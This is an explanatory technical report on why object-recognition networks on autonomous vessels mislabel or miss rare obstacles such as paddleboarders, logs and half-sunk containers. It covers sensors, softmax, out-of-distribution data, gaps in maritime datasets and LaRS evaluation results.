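# Unfamiliar objects at sea: how computer vision on autonomous vessels fails on paddleboarders, floating debris and other rare obstacles

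## How an autonomous vessel sees, and what makes an object unfamiliar to it

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with no crew aboard, steered by software, a remote operator or both. Operators use USVs for inspection, environmental monitoring, waste collection and patrols, and some designs carry cargo or passengers. Cameras and other sensors take the place of a human lookout, and a neural network finds and names the objects in the camera images. Engineers train the network by adjusting its internal numbers to fit a large set of example images in which people have marked the right answers. In maritime training sets, those images show mostly boats and buoys. Paddleboarders, swimmers, logs and drifting containers are rare or missing, and the network identifies them much less reliably.

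Two examples of the problem are a paddleboarder a few hundred metres off a beach and a log floating so low in a shipping lane that waves run over it.

### From the camera to the rudder

Trinh, Mercelis and Anwar (2024), in *A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision*, divide a typical USV into sensors, situation awareness and navigation. When a paddleboarder comes into view, the camera records a thin upright shape on a pale line. The shape contrasts with the water, so the network marks it as an object and gives it a label from its list, quite possibly "boat". The tracker, a program that links detections from one frame to the next, then works out the object's position, speed and heading. If the label is "boat", the route planner receives data describing a small boat moving at walking pace.

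*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a common planner design. At each step the planner simulates a limited set of course and speed changes, then scores each one on collision risk, the effort of the manoeuvre and compliance with the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. It chooses the option with the best overall score. In this case the USV probably steers clear of the "boat", and the wrong label does no harm yet. But any later calculation that relies on the label will assume the object behaves like a boat, and so won't account for the possibility of a person falling into the water and becoming a swimmer.

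The log, by contrast, appears in the image as a dark streak that disappears whenever a crest passes in front of it. The sea surface is full of dark streaks, so the network labels the log as water. It may report an object in an occasional frame, but trackers commonly require several detections in quick succession before they confirm one, so that spray and sun glitter don't fill the chart. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) recommends lightweight trackers at sea partly because they stay stable when observations are intermittent. A simple Bayesian filter, which predicts where an object should be next and corrects the prediction with each new detection, can maintain a track through a few frames without detections, but only once the track has started. The log never gets a track, so the planner treats its position as open water and may choose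 a course straight through it.

Both stories are illustrations, but their errors match those found in *LaRS* (Žust, Perš and Kristan, 2023), which tested 27 networks on images taken from boats. The networks often labelled objects from rare classes as "boat" and small obstacles as water.

### What the other sensors add

Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes. It reaches several nautical miles and works in the dark. Of the two usual marine types, S-band copes better with bad weather, while X-band resolves smaller targets, with a bearing resolution of between half a degree and one degree (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*). At one kilometre, half a degree spans almost nine metres, so a three-metre paddleboard shares its patch of the radar picture with a lot of moving water, which returns its own echoes (sea clutter).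 Detection also depends on an object's material, and *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) lists wooden boats and floating debris among the things radar may miss.

Lidar does the same job with laser light and measures distance to within about two centimetres, which makes it excellent for capturing the shape of nearby objects and for docking. But *NavEYE* (2026) puts the usual effective range of the lidar used in automated driving at only 100 to 200 metres. A log floating level with the surface also has almost nothing above the water for the beam to hit.

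Thermal cameras record heat radiation, so they work at night and, to some extent, through fog, smoke and glare. Their images are coarse, typically 640 by 512 pixels according to Liu and colleagues' comparison. A paddler's body is usually warmer than the sea and should stand out. A log that has drifted for weeks is roughly the same temperature as the water around it, so it should show little contrast.

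AIS, the automatic identification system, is a radio service through which ships report their identity, position, course and speed. An autonomous vessel can use it to identify another ship without an image, as long as that ship's crew has the transmitter switched on and has not falsified the data. This does not work for paddleboards and logs, which carry no transmitter.

Radar and AIS work best on large steel ships, which are also the objects that neural networks recognise best in camera images. These extra sensors help least with the objects the networks recognise least reliably, such as small, low, non-metallic ones close to shore. Detecting those depends heavily on the camera and on how the network interprets its images.

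### Three ways to label an image

In object detection, the network draws a rectangle around each object and gives it a class name and a confidence score. The software then discards every rectangle whose score falls below a threshold, which developers usually set where it gives the best results on test images of familiar objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that an object from outside the class list can then either clear the threshold under a wrong name or disappear from the output. Detection also represents shorelines and piers poorly, because they do not fit in a rectangle.

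Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel in the image to a category. Maritime systems often use only water, sky and obstacle, so anything that is neither water nor sky is treated as something to avoid, whether it is a pier or a paddleboarder. However, this method does not separate individual objects. Two paddlers side by side become one patch of obstacle, and a tracker cannot detect that there are two of them or that they are drifting apart.

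Panoptic segmentation combines the two by giving every pixel a category and each separate object its own outline and name. Žust and colleagues built the LaRS dataset for this task from scenes on lakes, rivers and seas. It has three background categories (water, sky and static obstacles) and eight object categories: boat, row boat, paddle board, buoy, swimmer, animal, float, and a catch-all "other". Some panoptic networks leave a region unnamed when no category has a high enough confidence score, which researchers call a void prediction.

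Two numbers describe how well any of these systems finds obstacles. Count the real obstacles that the system reports (true positives, TP), the reports with no obstacle behind them (false positives, FP) and the real obstacles that it misses (false negatives, FN). Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

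Precision is the share of reported obstacles that are real, and recall is the share of real obstacles that the system reports. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. In the three-category test on LaRS, an obstacle counts as found when the predicted obstacle pixels cover more than 70 per cent of it, and each separate patch of "obstacle" on open water counts as a false alarm. UNet, an older general-purpose network, had a recall of 70.6 per cent but a precision of 8.6 per cent, so more than nine in ten of its reports were false alarms. Its F1 was 15.4. The best network in the test, KNet, had a recall of 80.4 per cent, a precision of 67.6 per cent and an F1 of 73.4.

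A USV that relied on UNet would constantly brake for obstacles that weren't there, while one that relied on KNet would still miss about one obstacle in five by this count. The test is also lenient in a way that matters for paddleboarders, because it doesn't check whether the network identifies the type of obstacle. A paddler marked only as "obstacle" counts as a full success.

### Why the network always has an answer

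When a network does have to choose a name, it first computes a raw score for each class on its list. With N classes and scores z₁ to z_N, the usual last step, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{z_j}}$$

Each exponential is positive, and the denominator is their sum, so the N probabilities always add up to exactly one. Whatever the camera points at, the formula divides all the probability among the listed names, with nothing left for "none of these".

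Suppose that a network can classify objects only as boat, buoy or swimmer, and that an image produces the scores 3, 0 and 0. Softmax converts these to about 91 per cent boat and 4.5 per cent for each of the others. A different object that matches all three classes badly, with scores of −5, −8 and −8, also gets 91 per cent boat. Only the differences between the scores matter, because subtracting the same amount from every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. The network can therefore label an unfamiliar object a boat with high confidence just because it matches the other classes slightly worse.

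*Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) writes the softmax output as the probability of a class given the image *and given that the object belongs to one of the known classes*. That second condition is true for a boat but false for a log in front of the three-class network, so the 91 per cent does not apply to the log.

There are two obvious fixes. One is to add a class called "other", as LaRS does. Bendale and Boult (2015) accept in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that this helps with the odd objects developers thought to include, but nobody can collect examples of every possible unknown object. The other is to reject any answer with a low top probability, in the hope that unfamiliar objects will produce one. Bendale and Boult found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs do, and they call the threshold a relatively weak tool. A low top probability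 is also ambiguous evidence, because Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that high uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different things. A distant speck that could be a buoy or a swimmer can get a low top probability even if the network was trained on thousands of examples of both.

Some detectors score each class independently instead of using softmax, so they are not forced to choose a class. However, an unfamiliar object can then score low in every class, and the confidence threshold discards it. Using fewer classes does not solve the problem either. A network with only three classes, water, sky and obstacle, has a correct label for a log, but it still divides its probability among the three according to how closely the pixels resemble its training images, and it labels the log "water" when that is the closest match.

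### What "out-of-distribution" means

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it does not come from the same source of data as the training examples. Developers draw training pairs of an image x and its correct label y from a probability distribution P_train(x, y), and the vessel in service meets pairs from a distribution P_test(x, y). Results from a held-out test set are a fair guide to results at sea if the two distributions are the same, but this is no longer guaranteed if they differ. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, warn that the term has no generally agreed definition beyond this and that papers often leave its meaning implicit.

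For a vessel, an object is usefully defined as out-of-distribution if it is unlike what the training data contained and, because of that, performance measured on that data does not carry over to it. Being unlike the training data is not enough, since a boat in a new shade of green would qualify even though the difference is unimportant.

Several different situations go by the same name, and they call for different remedies.

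A known class can appear in unfamiliar conditions, as when a system trained on images from sunny afternoons encounters a motorboat at night. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of images changes but the correct label for any given image stays the same. In the LaRS tests, performance fell substantially on night scenes and was worst with rain, dirty lenses, and plants or debris in view. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain all of that loss, because a dark image also holds less information.

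A known class can also have too few examples. The LaRS list includes "paddle board", so a network trained on it can use the right label, but boats vastly outnumber paddleboards in the data. Sinha and colleagues note that even when inputs in training and service follow the same distribution, a network may do badly on rare ones because its finite set of training examples barely covered them.

Other objects fall outside the class list, such as a log in front of a detector trained only on boats and buoys. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this semantic shift: the set of correct labels has changed, so the network should not label the object. More training images of boats would not help the detector recognize the log. In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) reserve the term "out-of-distribution"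 for this situation and call rare members of a known class anomalies. The distinction is useful, although researchers do not yet agree on the terms.

Finally, a vessel can recognize an object and still miss what it means. A diver-down flag on a small moored boat signals that people are underwater nearby. The detector correctly identifies a boat and the tracker correctly reports that it is stationary, so measuring precision and recall would show no error. The planner then passes the boat at a distance that would be fine for any other moored boat, and the vessel goes over the divers. Christensen and colleagues, who tested vision-language models on scenes of this sort, describe them as cases where the right action depends on meaning and cannot be determined from geometry alone.

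### Hard cases

A kayak has no entry of its own on the LaRS list, and an annotator could reasonably label it "row boat", "boat" or "other". Under "boat", it is an unusual member of the best-covered class. For a detector whose list has only cargo ships and ferries, the same kayak is an unknown object. Whether the same image of a kayak is out-of-distribution therefore depends partly on the words someone chose when labelling.

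A paddleboarder lying flat on the board still belongs to one of the network's listed classes, but appears as a low, pale shape that resembles a swimmer or debris. If nearly all the training examples show people standing, this is a rare class in an unfamiliar pose, and counting the paddleboards in the dataset will overstate how well prepared the network is.

A catch-all "other" class covers a half-sunk container, but that doesn't mean the model has learnt what one looks like. The examples in that class are whatever the annotators happened to come across, and a steel corner sticking out of grey water may resemble none of them.

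A drone boat shaped like a surfboard may resemble the boards in the training images closely enough that a monitor checking only pixels would not flag it. Its speed distinguishes it from a real board, since nobody paddles at 25 knots. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) evaluates checks on whether an object's class and motion are consistent, with disguised uncrewed vessels as the threat. Whether an object counts as unfamiliar therefore also depends on which data are compared, because an object that looks ordinary in a single frame can move very strangely over ten seconds of track.

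### A boundary that nobody can draw

A serious objection to all of this is that nobody can write down P_train. Developers have a collection of images but no procedure for determining whether a new image could have come from the process that produced them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, even ordinary test images lie outside the region that the training images enclose, so only the training images themselves are unambiguously inside the distribution.

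They illustrate it by brightening photographs from a standard ten-class set in steps. A network that labels 93.7 per cent of the originals correctly drops to 80.4 per cent at the first step, then to 55.2 and 37.9 per cent at the next two. Someone has to choose the step at which the pictures count as outside the distribution. The same is true of images taken at sea as dusk falls, or of a log as it soaks up water and sinks lower.

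Guérin and colleagues also offer a practical answer, which is to measure performance instead of looking for the boundary. A set of images is out-of-distribution for a network if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This definition is unambiguous once the threshold is set, and because it applies to one particular network, retraining can bring a set of images back into distribution. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) similarly argues that in deployment it is more practical to map where a specific model is safe and where it is risky. This approach is also more useful to a vessel's owner, because an ordinary motorboat that the network misses is more dangerous than a strange barge that it handles correctly.

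The reply is limited because it applies only to sets of images, and the vessel has to decide about the single shape now 300 metres ahead. Averages can also hide failures on rare objects. If one obstacle in a hundred is a paddleboard, a network that misses every paddleboard loses only one percentage point of overall recall. Recall therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of object in each condition. For half-sunk containers at dusk, that requires labelled images of them in that light, which hardly anyone has.

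## Gaps in the training data

Trinh and colleagues reviewed 38 datasets made for USVs and sorted the labels into 29 categories. There are separate categories for aircraft carriers, submarines, missile boats, landing ships and destroyers, but none for logs or drifting containers, for which the nearest fits are "waste" and "float". Among the datasets whose labels the review tabulates, only LaRS covers paddleboards.

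### What the public datasets cover

Much of the public data covers only ships. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest open datasets. Over three months, the researchers recorded video from a 35-metre supply vessel in the waters around Zhoushan, on the Chinese coast, and kept 100,576 images containing 381,378 objects, all labelled "ship". They argue that a ship's type matters little for avoiding a collision, and that many of the ships are too distant for an annotator to identify their type.

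They also deleted all footage without a ship in it, which excluded any log drifting through empty water. A log that drifted past a ship may well be in the dataset but unlabelled, which is arguably worse. Training normally penalises a detector for reporting anything the annotators didn't label, so an unlabelled log teaches the network to treat logs as background.

The four classes in *MVTD* (2025), a set of 182 videos for testing trackers, are boat, ship, sailboat and USV. Datasets of floating waste are just as narrow, but cover debris instead of vessels. FloW, made for boats that collect rubbish from lakes and rivers, has a single category, which *USVTrack* (2025) lists as "bottle". Training on FloW gives a network many examples of small debris but none of anything the size of a tree trunk.

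| Dataset | Year | Images | Recorded in | Labelled objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMD | 2017 | 17,450 | Singapore | Several vessel types, buoys, kayaks, swimmers |
| SeaShips | 2018 | 31,455 (7,000 released) | China | Six types of ship |
| MaSTr1325 | 2019 | 1,325 | Slovenia | Obstacle, with no finer division |
| FloW | 2021 | 2,000 | China | Bottles |
| ROSEBUD | 2022 | 549 | United States | Boats, bridges, plants and debris |
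| LaRS | 2023 | 4,006 | Many countries | Eight categories, including paddle board and "other" |
| SeePerSea | 2025 | 11,561 | United States, Barbados, South Korea | Ship, buoy, other |
| WUTDet | 2026 | 100,576 | China | Ship |

Some datasets include people in the water. MassMIND, a set of 2,900 thermal images from the United States, has a category for living obstacles, according to *Event Detection in Videos* (2026). *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* (Kiefer, Kristan and colleagues, 2022) extended SeaDronesSee to 14,227 images, largely of swimmers. But drones took those images from heights of 5 to 260 metres, often looking steeply down. In images from a camera on a small boat, a swimmer appears as a head near the horizon, partly hidden by waves.

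The datasets are hard to pool because their labels rarely match. A kayak is labeled "kayak" in SMD, "ship" in SeePerSea and "obstacle" in MaSTr1325. A developer who merges the three has to relabel thousands of objects or use the coarsest category.

### How Žust and colleagues built LaRS

LaRS is the most deliberate attempt so far to cover what other datasets leave out. Žust and colleagues drew its 4,006 labelled images (key frames) from three kinds of source. They took 897 from 396 web videos, which they found by searching for missing scenes with prompts such as "canal tour", "polar kayaking", "boat parade" and "night-time boat ride". They took another 1,354 from 494 sequences they recorded themselves, partly on holiday. The remaining 1,755 came from older datasets, including 1,323 from MaSTr1325.

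The LaRS team also ran an existing obstacle-segmentation network over the web videos and their own recordings and checked its output by eye. They added frames where the network missed an obstacle or classified a reflection as one. LaRS is therefore harder than typical conditions on the water, and its proportions do not indicate how often a vessel will meet each kind of object.

A professional company then labelled every pixel. To check the labels, Žust and colleagues trained networks on the whole dataset and looked at where the predictions differed most from the labels, which revealed errors in 210 images. A manual check of the individual objects found about 3,600 more errors, roughly one for every six objects.

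The finished dataset contains 14,570 boats and ships, which make up 69.4 per cent of all the objects. It also has 2,570 buoys, 879 row boats, 770 swimmers and 765 animals. The paddle board class, which includes surfboards, has 343 examples, or 1.6 per cent. The float class, which covers floating platforms, has 48, or 0.2 per cent. Everything else on the water shares the label "other", which has 1,044 examples.

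LaRS contains about 42 boats for every paddleboard. At least 158 of its 343 paddleboards are in the test set, which leaves at most 185 for training. Unsurprisingly, networks trained on LaRS often misclassify paddleboards as boats. Night scenes are also scarce, making up only 46 of the 4,006 frames. If the test set received its usual 30 per cent share of those, the steep drop in night-time performance that Žust and colleagues reported is based on about 14 images.

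### One network, several training sets

Žust and colleagues measured how much the choice of training data matters by training KNet, their best network, on several datasets and testing each version on the same LaRS test images. KNet's F1 score was 40.2 when trained on MaSTr1325 and 39.5 when trained on ROSEBUD, which contains only rivers. The score was 60.6 with ROSEBUD and MaSTr1478, an extension of MaSTr1325, combined, and 73.4 with LaRS itself.

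MaSTr1478 adds just 153 images, from inland waters with strong reflections, to the Slovenian sea scenes in MaSTr1325. Training on the larger set raised F1 on LaRS from 40.2 to 58.6. The whole gain came from precision, which rose from 28.2 to 52.1 per cent, while recall fell slightly, from 69.9 to 67.0 per cent. The network trained only on MaSTr1325 already found most of the obstacles in LaRS, but it also reported many that weren't there because it hadn't been trained on calm, mirror-like water.

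This is good evidence that a network trained in one place can do badly in another. It is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar objects, because the test does not distinguish between types of obstacle. Training on LaRS raised recall to 80.4 per cent, and some of that gain may come from seeing a wider range of objects. But LaRS also has more training images than the older sets, from more places and in more kinds of light. The experiment does not separate these effects. To isolate the effect of object type, someone would have to keep the places the same, remove every paddleboard from the training images and measure recall on paddleboards alone.

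The comparison may understate the effect of location. LaRS contains nearly all of MaSTr1325, so the network trained on MaSTr1325 may have been tested on some of its own training images.

### Where the gaps come from

Researchers record where they live and work. Of the 38 datasets Trinh and colleagues counted, ten come from China, five from the United States and five from Slovenia, while eight give no clear location. *SeePerSea* (Jeong, Chadda and colleagues, 2025) contains data collected over an unusually long period of four years, but from only four places: two lakes in New Hampshire, the port of Busan and the coast off Holetown in Barbados.

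Camera position also affects how large the objects in a dataset appear. SeaShips comes from port surveillance cameras, and in its public part only 0.16 per cent of the labelled ships cover 32 by 32 pixels or less. In WUTDet, filmed from a moving vessel, about 35 per cent are that small. A paddleboarder several hundred metres away also appears small, and a network trained mainly on large, close ships has trained on few objects of that size.

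The season of recording also affects which obstacles appear in the data. Rivers carry logs out to sea mostly after storms and floods, while paddleboarders prefer warm, calm days. A three-month recording campaign, like the one behind WUTDet, can easily miss one or the other.

Dataset builders also have to choose the object classes before labelling starts. Jeong and colleagues based their three classes on the collision regulations and the international buoyage system. "Ship" covers any watercraft, including kayaks and a raft with people on it, "buoy" covers aids to navigation, and "other" covers anything else that might endanger a vessel, such as fishing nets and floating docks. These classes are sensible for navigation, but they make "other" a small, mixed class, with 1,833 examples compared with 22,874 ships and 11,337 buoys.

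Jeong and colleagues then trained two common detectors on the data and scored them by average precision, which summarises precision and recall over a range of confidence thresholds and is given here out of 100. On the test images, YOLOv9 scored 65 for ships, 34 for buoys and 27 for "other", while RT-DETR scored 36, 10 and 1. Size is probably a large part of the explanation, as half of the "other" objects cover 28 pixels or fewer and half of the buoys 38 or fewer, while the median ship covers 794. A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both detectors also did poorly on buoys, of which there are more than 11,000.

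Labelling is expensive, especially pixel by pixel. Trinh and colleagues found that datasets with rectangles around objects range from thousands to millions of images, while most of those with pixel labels have a few hundred to a few thousand. Ambiguous objects take the longest to label, and some projects remove them. In SeaDronesSee, Kiefer and colleagues blacked out regions containing ambiguous or hard-to-label objects. This keeps errors out of the labels, but it also removes some of the objects this report covers.

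Finally, developers usually build a maritime network by taking one already trained on everyday photographs and training it further on a smaller set of maritime images. Of the 13 best entries in Kiefer and colleagues' drone-detection contest, 12 had started with ImageNet or COCO, two large collections of general photographs. Liang and colleagues point out that such collections come mainly from land and cities and mostly show pedestrians, vehicles and household objects.

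Starting with a network trained on general images is still worthwhile, because a few thousand pictures of boats are too few to teach it about edges, textures and shapes from scratch. But general training alone is not enough for detecting objects at sea. In *Neptune-X*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) tested Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a text prompt names. It scored a mean average precision (mAP, the average over all classes) of 8.42 out of 100 on their maritime test images, and 65.03 after further training on their own maritime images. Part of that gain may come from learning what the category names cover, since two of the five, "floating object" and "fixed object", are vague prompts.

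### Private datasets

Companies may have filled some of these gaps already. Sea Machines, which sells automation systems for boats, makes a camera system called AI-ris that warns the crew of obstacles. According to Yachting Magazine's *Introducing AI-ris from Sea Machines*, the company trained it on more than 25 million images, containing over 35 million examples of marine targets, and adds images each year from test boats and from customers who share their voyage data. The training set has thousands of times as many images as LaRS.

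Outsiders cannot tell how many of those targets are logs. When the article was written, AI-ris sorted objects into powerboats, sailboats, marine mammals and a miscellaneous group that included kayaks, swimmers, logs and navigation marks, though the company planned eight more categories. The article repeats a claim of 99 to 100 per cent accuracy when an object covers at least 20 pixels. It does not identify the test set, give a false alarm rate or break down the results by kind of object, so a system that did very well on powerboats and badly on logs could still reach that figure.

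Research datasets can be just as hard to access. Trinh and colleagues list KOLOMVERSE, with more than two million images from Korean waters, and SeaSAW, with 1.9 million from the United States and Europe, among the large datasets that are not readily available. A buyer, insurer or regulator who wants to know whether a vessel's network was trained on images of half-sunk containers has to rely on what the developer says.

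### Estimating what is missing

A developer who does have the data can estimate how much of the world it lacks. The method is known as Good–Turing estimation, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, who had the idea. Suppose that a dataset has N labelled objects and that n₁ kinds of object appear in it exactly once. Then the chance that the next object belongs to a kind that is not in the dataset at all is roughly

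$$P(\text{new kind})\approx\frac{n_1}{N}$$

To see why, we can remove one object from the dataset at random and treat it as one the vessel has just met. Its kind is missing from the remaining data only if it was the sole example, which is true of n₁ of the N objects.

If 40 kinds of object appear only once among 20,000 labelled objects, the estimated chance that the next object is of a kind missing from the data is 40/20,000, or one in 500. A vessel that passes 50 objects a day would therefore meet a new kind about every ten days.

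The formula is valid only if the labelled objects are independent draws from the waters where the vessel will operate, which is far from true of maritime datasets. Ten consecutive video frames of the same log produce ten labels, so logs are not counted as a kind seen only once, even if the dataset contains no other log. Suppose the 20,000 labels come from only 2,000 separate encounters. The 40 kinds with a single label were each met only once, and the same will be true of some kinds with several labels, so the estimate rises to at least 40/2,000, or 2 per cent. For the same vessel, that means at least one object a day of a kind absent from the training data.

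The method also needs labels fine enough to show which objects are rare. LaRS has nearly 21,000 objects, about the right number for the example, but none of its classes has only one member, so the formula would return zero. The kinds of object that appear only once are somewhere among the 1,044 objects labelled "other". Identifying each of these by hand would take a few days and would give a better indication of the dataset's coverage than its total size does.

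The estimate measures only how often the vessel leaves the territory that its data covers, and tests have to establish what happens then.

### How many encounters a safety claim needs

Those tests need a lot of encounters. Suppose a network misses a certain kind of object with probability p at each encounter. If encounters are independent, the chance of n in a row without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true miss rate is below p needs this chance to be at most 5 per cent:

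$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the system misses one object, the tester needs about 4,700 encounters.

The LaRS test contains 158 paddleboards. If a network found all of them, the result would show only that its miss rate is probably below 1.9 per cent, or about 1 in 53. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and a harbour ferry that meets one paddleboarder a day would need more than eight years to collect them. Thousands of frames of the same paddler don't help much, since a network that misses her in one frame is likely to miss her in the next. Each encounter also tests only one version of the software,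 so the results no longer strictly apply after retraining.

The count also starts again for each kind of object and each condition, and nobody is going to arrange 3,000 meetings with half-sunk containers.

### What better data can fix

Collecting images for a known weakness works well. The best example is the 153 inland images in MaSTr1478, which added 18 points of F1 with very little labelling. That weakness was common, though, and calm water is easy to find and film. Developers can also film people on paddleboards at different distances, in different poses and at dusk, which is probably the most useful step for paddleboarders. Staging scenes is less practical for half-submerged containers.

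Synthetic images are the obvious substitute, and Guo and colleagues have measured what such images add. They use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step, guided by a text description and a layout of boxes marking each object's position and category. They take layouts from real training images, flip or resize the boxes, change the description of the scene and the water, and generate a new picture for each. One program discards pictures that don't match their description, and a second discards those in which an object doesn't look like its category. A detector trained on the real images then ranks the rest by difficulty, and the researchers add the hardest to the training set.

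Three versions of the YOLO detector improved by 3.1 to 3.9 mAP points on real test images. YOLOv10, for instance, rose from 39.99 to 43.62. The gains were largest in the categories and conditions where the detector had been weakest. Choosing images by difficulty instead of at random helped noticeably with 5,000 images (43.11 against 41.48) but hardly at all with 10,000 (43.62 against 43.31). Increasing the number from 10,000 to 20,000 brought no significant further improvement.

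*Domain Adaptation from Generated Multi-Weather Images for Unsupervised Maritime Object Classification* (Song, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses generated images to train a classifier for real photographs in which some categories are rare. The generated set has equal numbers of each category and varied weather. Accuracy rose most for the rare categories and rare weather. The task is easier than the one a vessel faces, because the classifier has to name an object but doesn't have to find it first.

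*Enhancing Maritime Object Detection in Real-Time with RT-DETR and Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that a detector trained on real and synthetic images scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 89 under a lenient rule for how closely predicted boxes must fit objects. The detector beat a baseline trained only on real images, but it also had a different design, and the largest single gain came from a change to how it combines image features. Differences between synthetic and real images still caused occasional false alarms near the horizon, where distant obstacles first appear.

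These gains are useful, but they apply only to objects that were already on the list. Guo and colleagues' generator can draw a ship in fog because someone specified a ship and fog. It works from five categories, and any "floating object" it draws will look like the floating objects in its training pictures. The program that discards unconvincing objects probably makes this worse, since it would discard truly odd debris. A developer should also ask a general image generator for pictures of half-sunk containers, but someone has to think of containers first.

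Mining failures can, in principle, turn up objects nobody thought to include, because a camera records whatever is in front of it. But someone has to notice the failure. Žust and colleagues had people look at the network's output. If a vessel in service fails to detect a log and passes three metres to one side of it, its record shows open water and an uneventful trip, and nobody has a reason to watch that stretch of video. The failures discovered without anyone looking for them tend to be the ones that end in a collision.

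Even a fleet that reviewed all its footage would still meet kinds of object missing from its training data. If its engineers collected several hundred images of each of the 40 kinds that appeared once, the network would be ready for those 40. But during the extra months at sea, the cameras would also have recorded a garden shed, a dead whale and an inflatable flamingo, once each, and these would be counted in the new n₁. The estimated share of unseen kinds falls as the dataset grows, but it stays above zero as long as the cameras keep recording things that nobody has labelled before.

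## How recognition fails: wrong names, missed objects and withheld answers

A network can fail on an unfamiliar object in three ways. It may outline the object but give it the wrong name (misclassification). It may label the object's pixels as water (missed detection). Or it may leave the pixels unlabeled (void prediction).

Žust and colleagues published the best public evidence on how often each happens. Their confusion matrix sets the true class of each object in the LaRS test images against the network's output. The network is Mask2Former, which proposes outlines and then names them. They used a version built on an image-processing network called Swin-B, and it was the best of their eight panoptic entries. The matrix covers 8,233 objects, and its counts give these percentages:

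| True class | Objects | Right name | Wrong name | Void | Taken for water | Obstacle, counting void | Obstacle, not counting void |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat or ship | 5,554 | 47 | 11 | 25 | 16 | 83 | 58 |
| Row boat | 401 | 54 | 22 | 19 | 4 | 96 | 76 |
| Paddle board | 158 | 39 | 35 | 25 | 2 | 98 | 73 |
| Buoy | 864 | 35 | 12 | 22 | 31 | 69 | 47 |
| Swimmer | 391 | 48 | 15 | 23 | 14 | 86 | 64 |
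| Animal | 374 | 28 | 4 | 31 | 37 | 63 | 32 |
| Float | 20 | 5 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Other | 471 | 15 | 41 | 17 | 27 | 72 | 56 |

"Wrong name" includes the label "static obstacle", which is meant for piers and shorelines. The network also labelled 30 objects, nearly all of them boats, as sky. The last two columns give the share of each class that the network treated as some kind of obstacle, first with void regions included and then without them.

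The network named 61 of the 158 paddleboards correctly, called 30 (19 per cent) boats, left 39 unnamed and mistook only three for water. Of the 471 "other" objects, it named 70 correctly and mistook 128 (27 per cent) for water, so an "other" object was about 14 times as likely as a paddleboard to be missed in this way. Three cases are too few to give a precise rate for paddleboards. If the 158 paddleboards were independent cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 5.5 per cent, and the uncertainty is larger because some frames come from the same video. Even so, the 27 per cent rate for "other" objects is far above that range.

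The 27 per cent miss rate for the catch-all "other" class is the nearest available figure for debris, but it is not specific to logs or containers. A log awash is probably harder to detect than most objects in that class.

The table doesn't show that networks miss objects because those objects are rare in training. Buoys are the second most common class in LaRS, yet networks miss them more often than "other" objects. Row boats are much rarer than buoys and are hardly ever missed. The classes missed most often have many small objects, such as buoys and animals (often ducks). Boats account for 905 of the 1,516 objects taken for water, and many of those were probably far away. Rarity seems to matter much more for whether networks name an object correctly.

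The contrast between paddleboards and debris also depends on whether the software counts void regions as obstacles. The network flags 98 per cent of paddleboards and 72 per cent of "other" objects if void regions count, but 73 and 56 per cent if they don't.

### How much of the error is in the names

Researchers usually summarise these failures in one number, panoptic quality (PQ). It rests on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that a predicted outline shares with the real object, divided by the total area that the two cover. A prediction is a true positive if it has the right class and an IoU above 0.5. For each class,

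$$PQ=\underbrace{\frac{\sum_{TP} IoU}{|TP|}}_{\text{segmentation quality}}\times\underbrace{\frac{|TP|}{|TP|+\tfrac12|FP|+\tfrac12|FN|}}_{\text{recognition quality}}$$

Segmentation quality is the average accuracy of the matched outlines. Recognition quality is the F1 score. The final score is the average over the classes.

Suppose a network outlines ten paddleboards with an average IoU of 0.8, but labels six as paddleboards and four as boats. Recognition quality for paddleboards is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75, and PQ is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The four mislabeled paddleboards also count as false positives for the boat class, so each error lowers the scores of both classes.

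The class-agnostic variant treats all objects as one class. In the example, all ten paddleboards become true positives and PQ rises to 0.80. This variant suits collision avoidance better, and Žust and colleagues report it because they consider a wrong name less critical than a missed obstacle.

Ignoring names raised Mask2Former's recognition quality on objects from 29.7 to 44.6, according to the paper's table, though the text gives the first figure as 27.7. This only partly supports Žust and colleagues' conclusion that misclassification is a major source of error, because the comparison also changes how the score is averaged. The first score is an average over eight classes, so the 20 floats count as much as the 5,554 boats. The second pools all the objects, two-thirds of which are boats.

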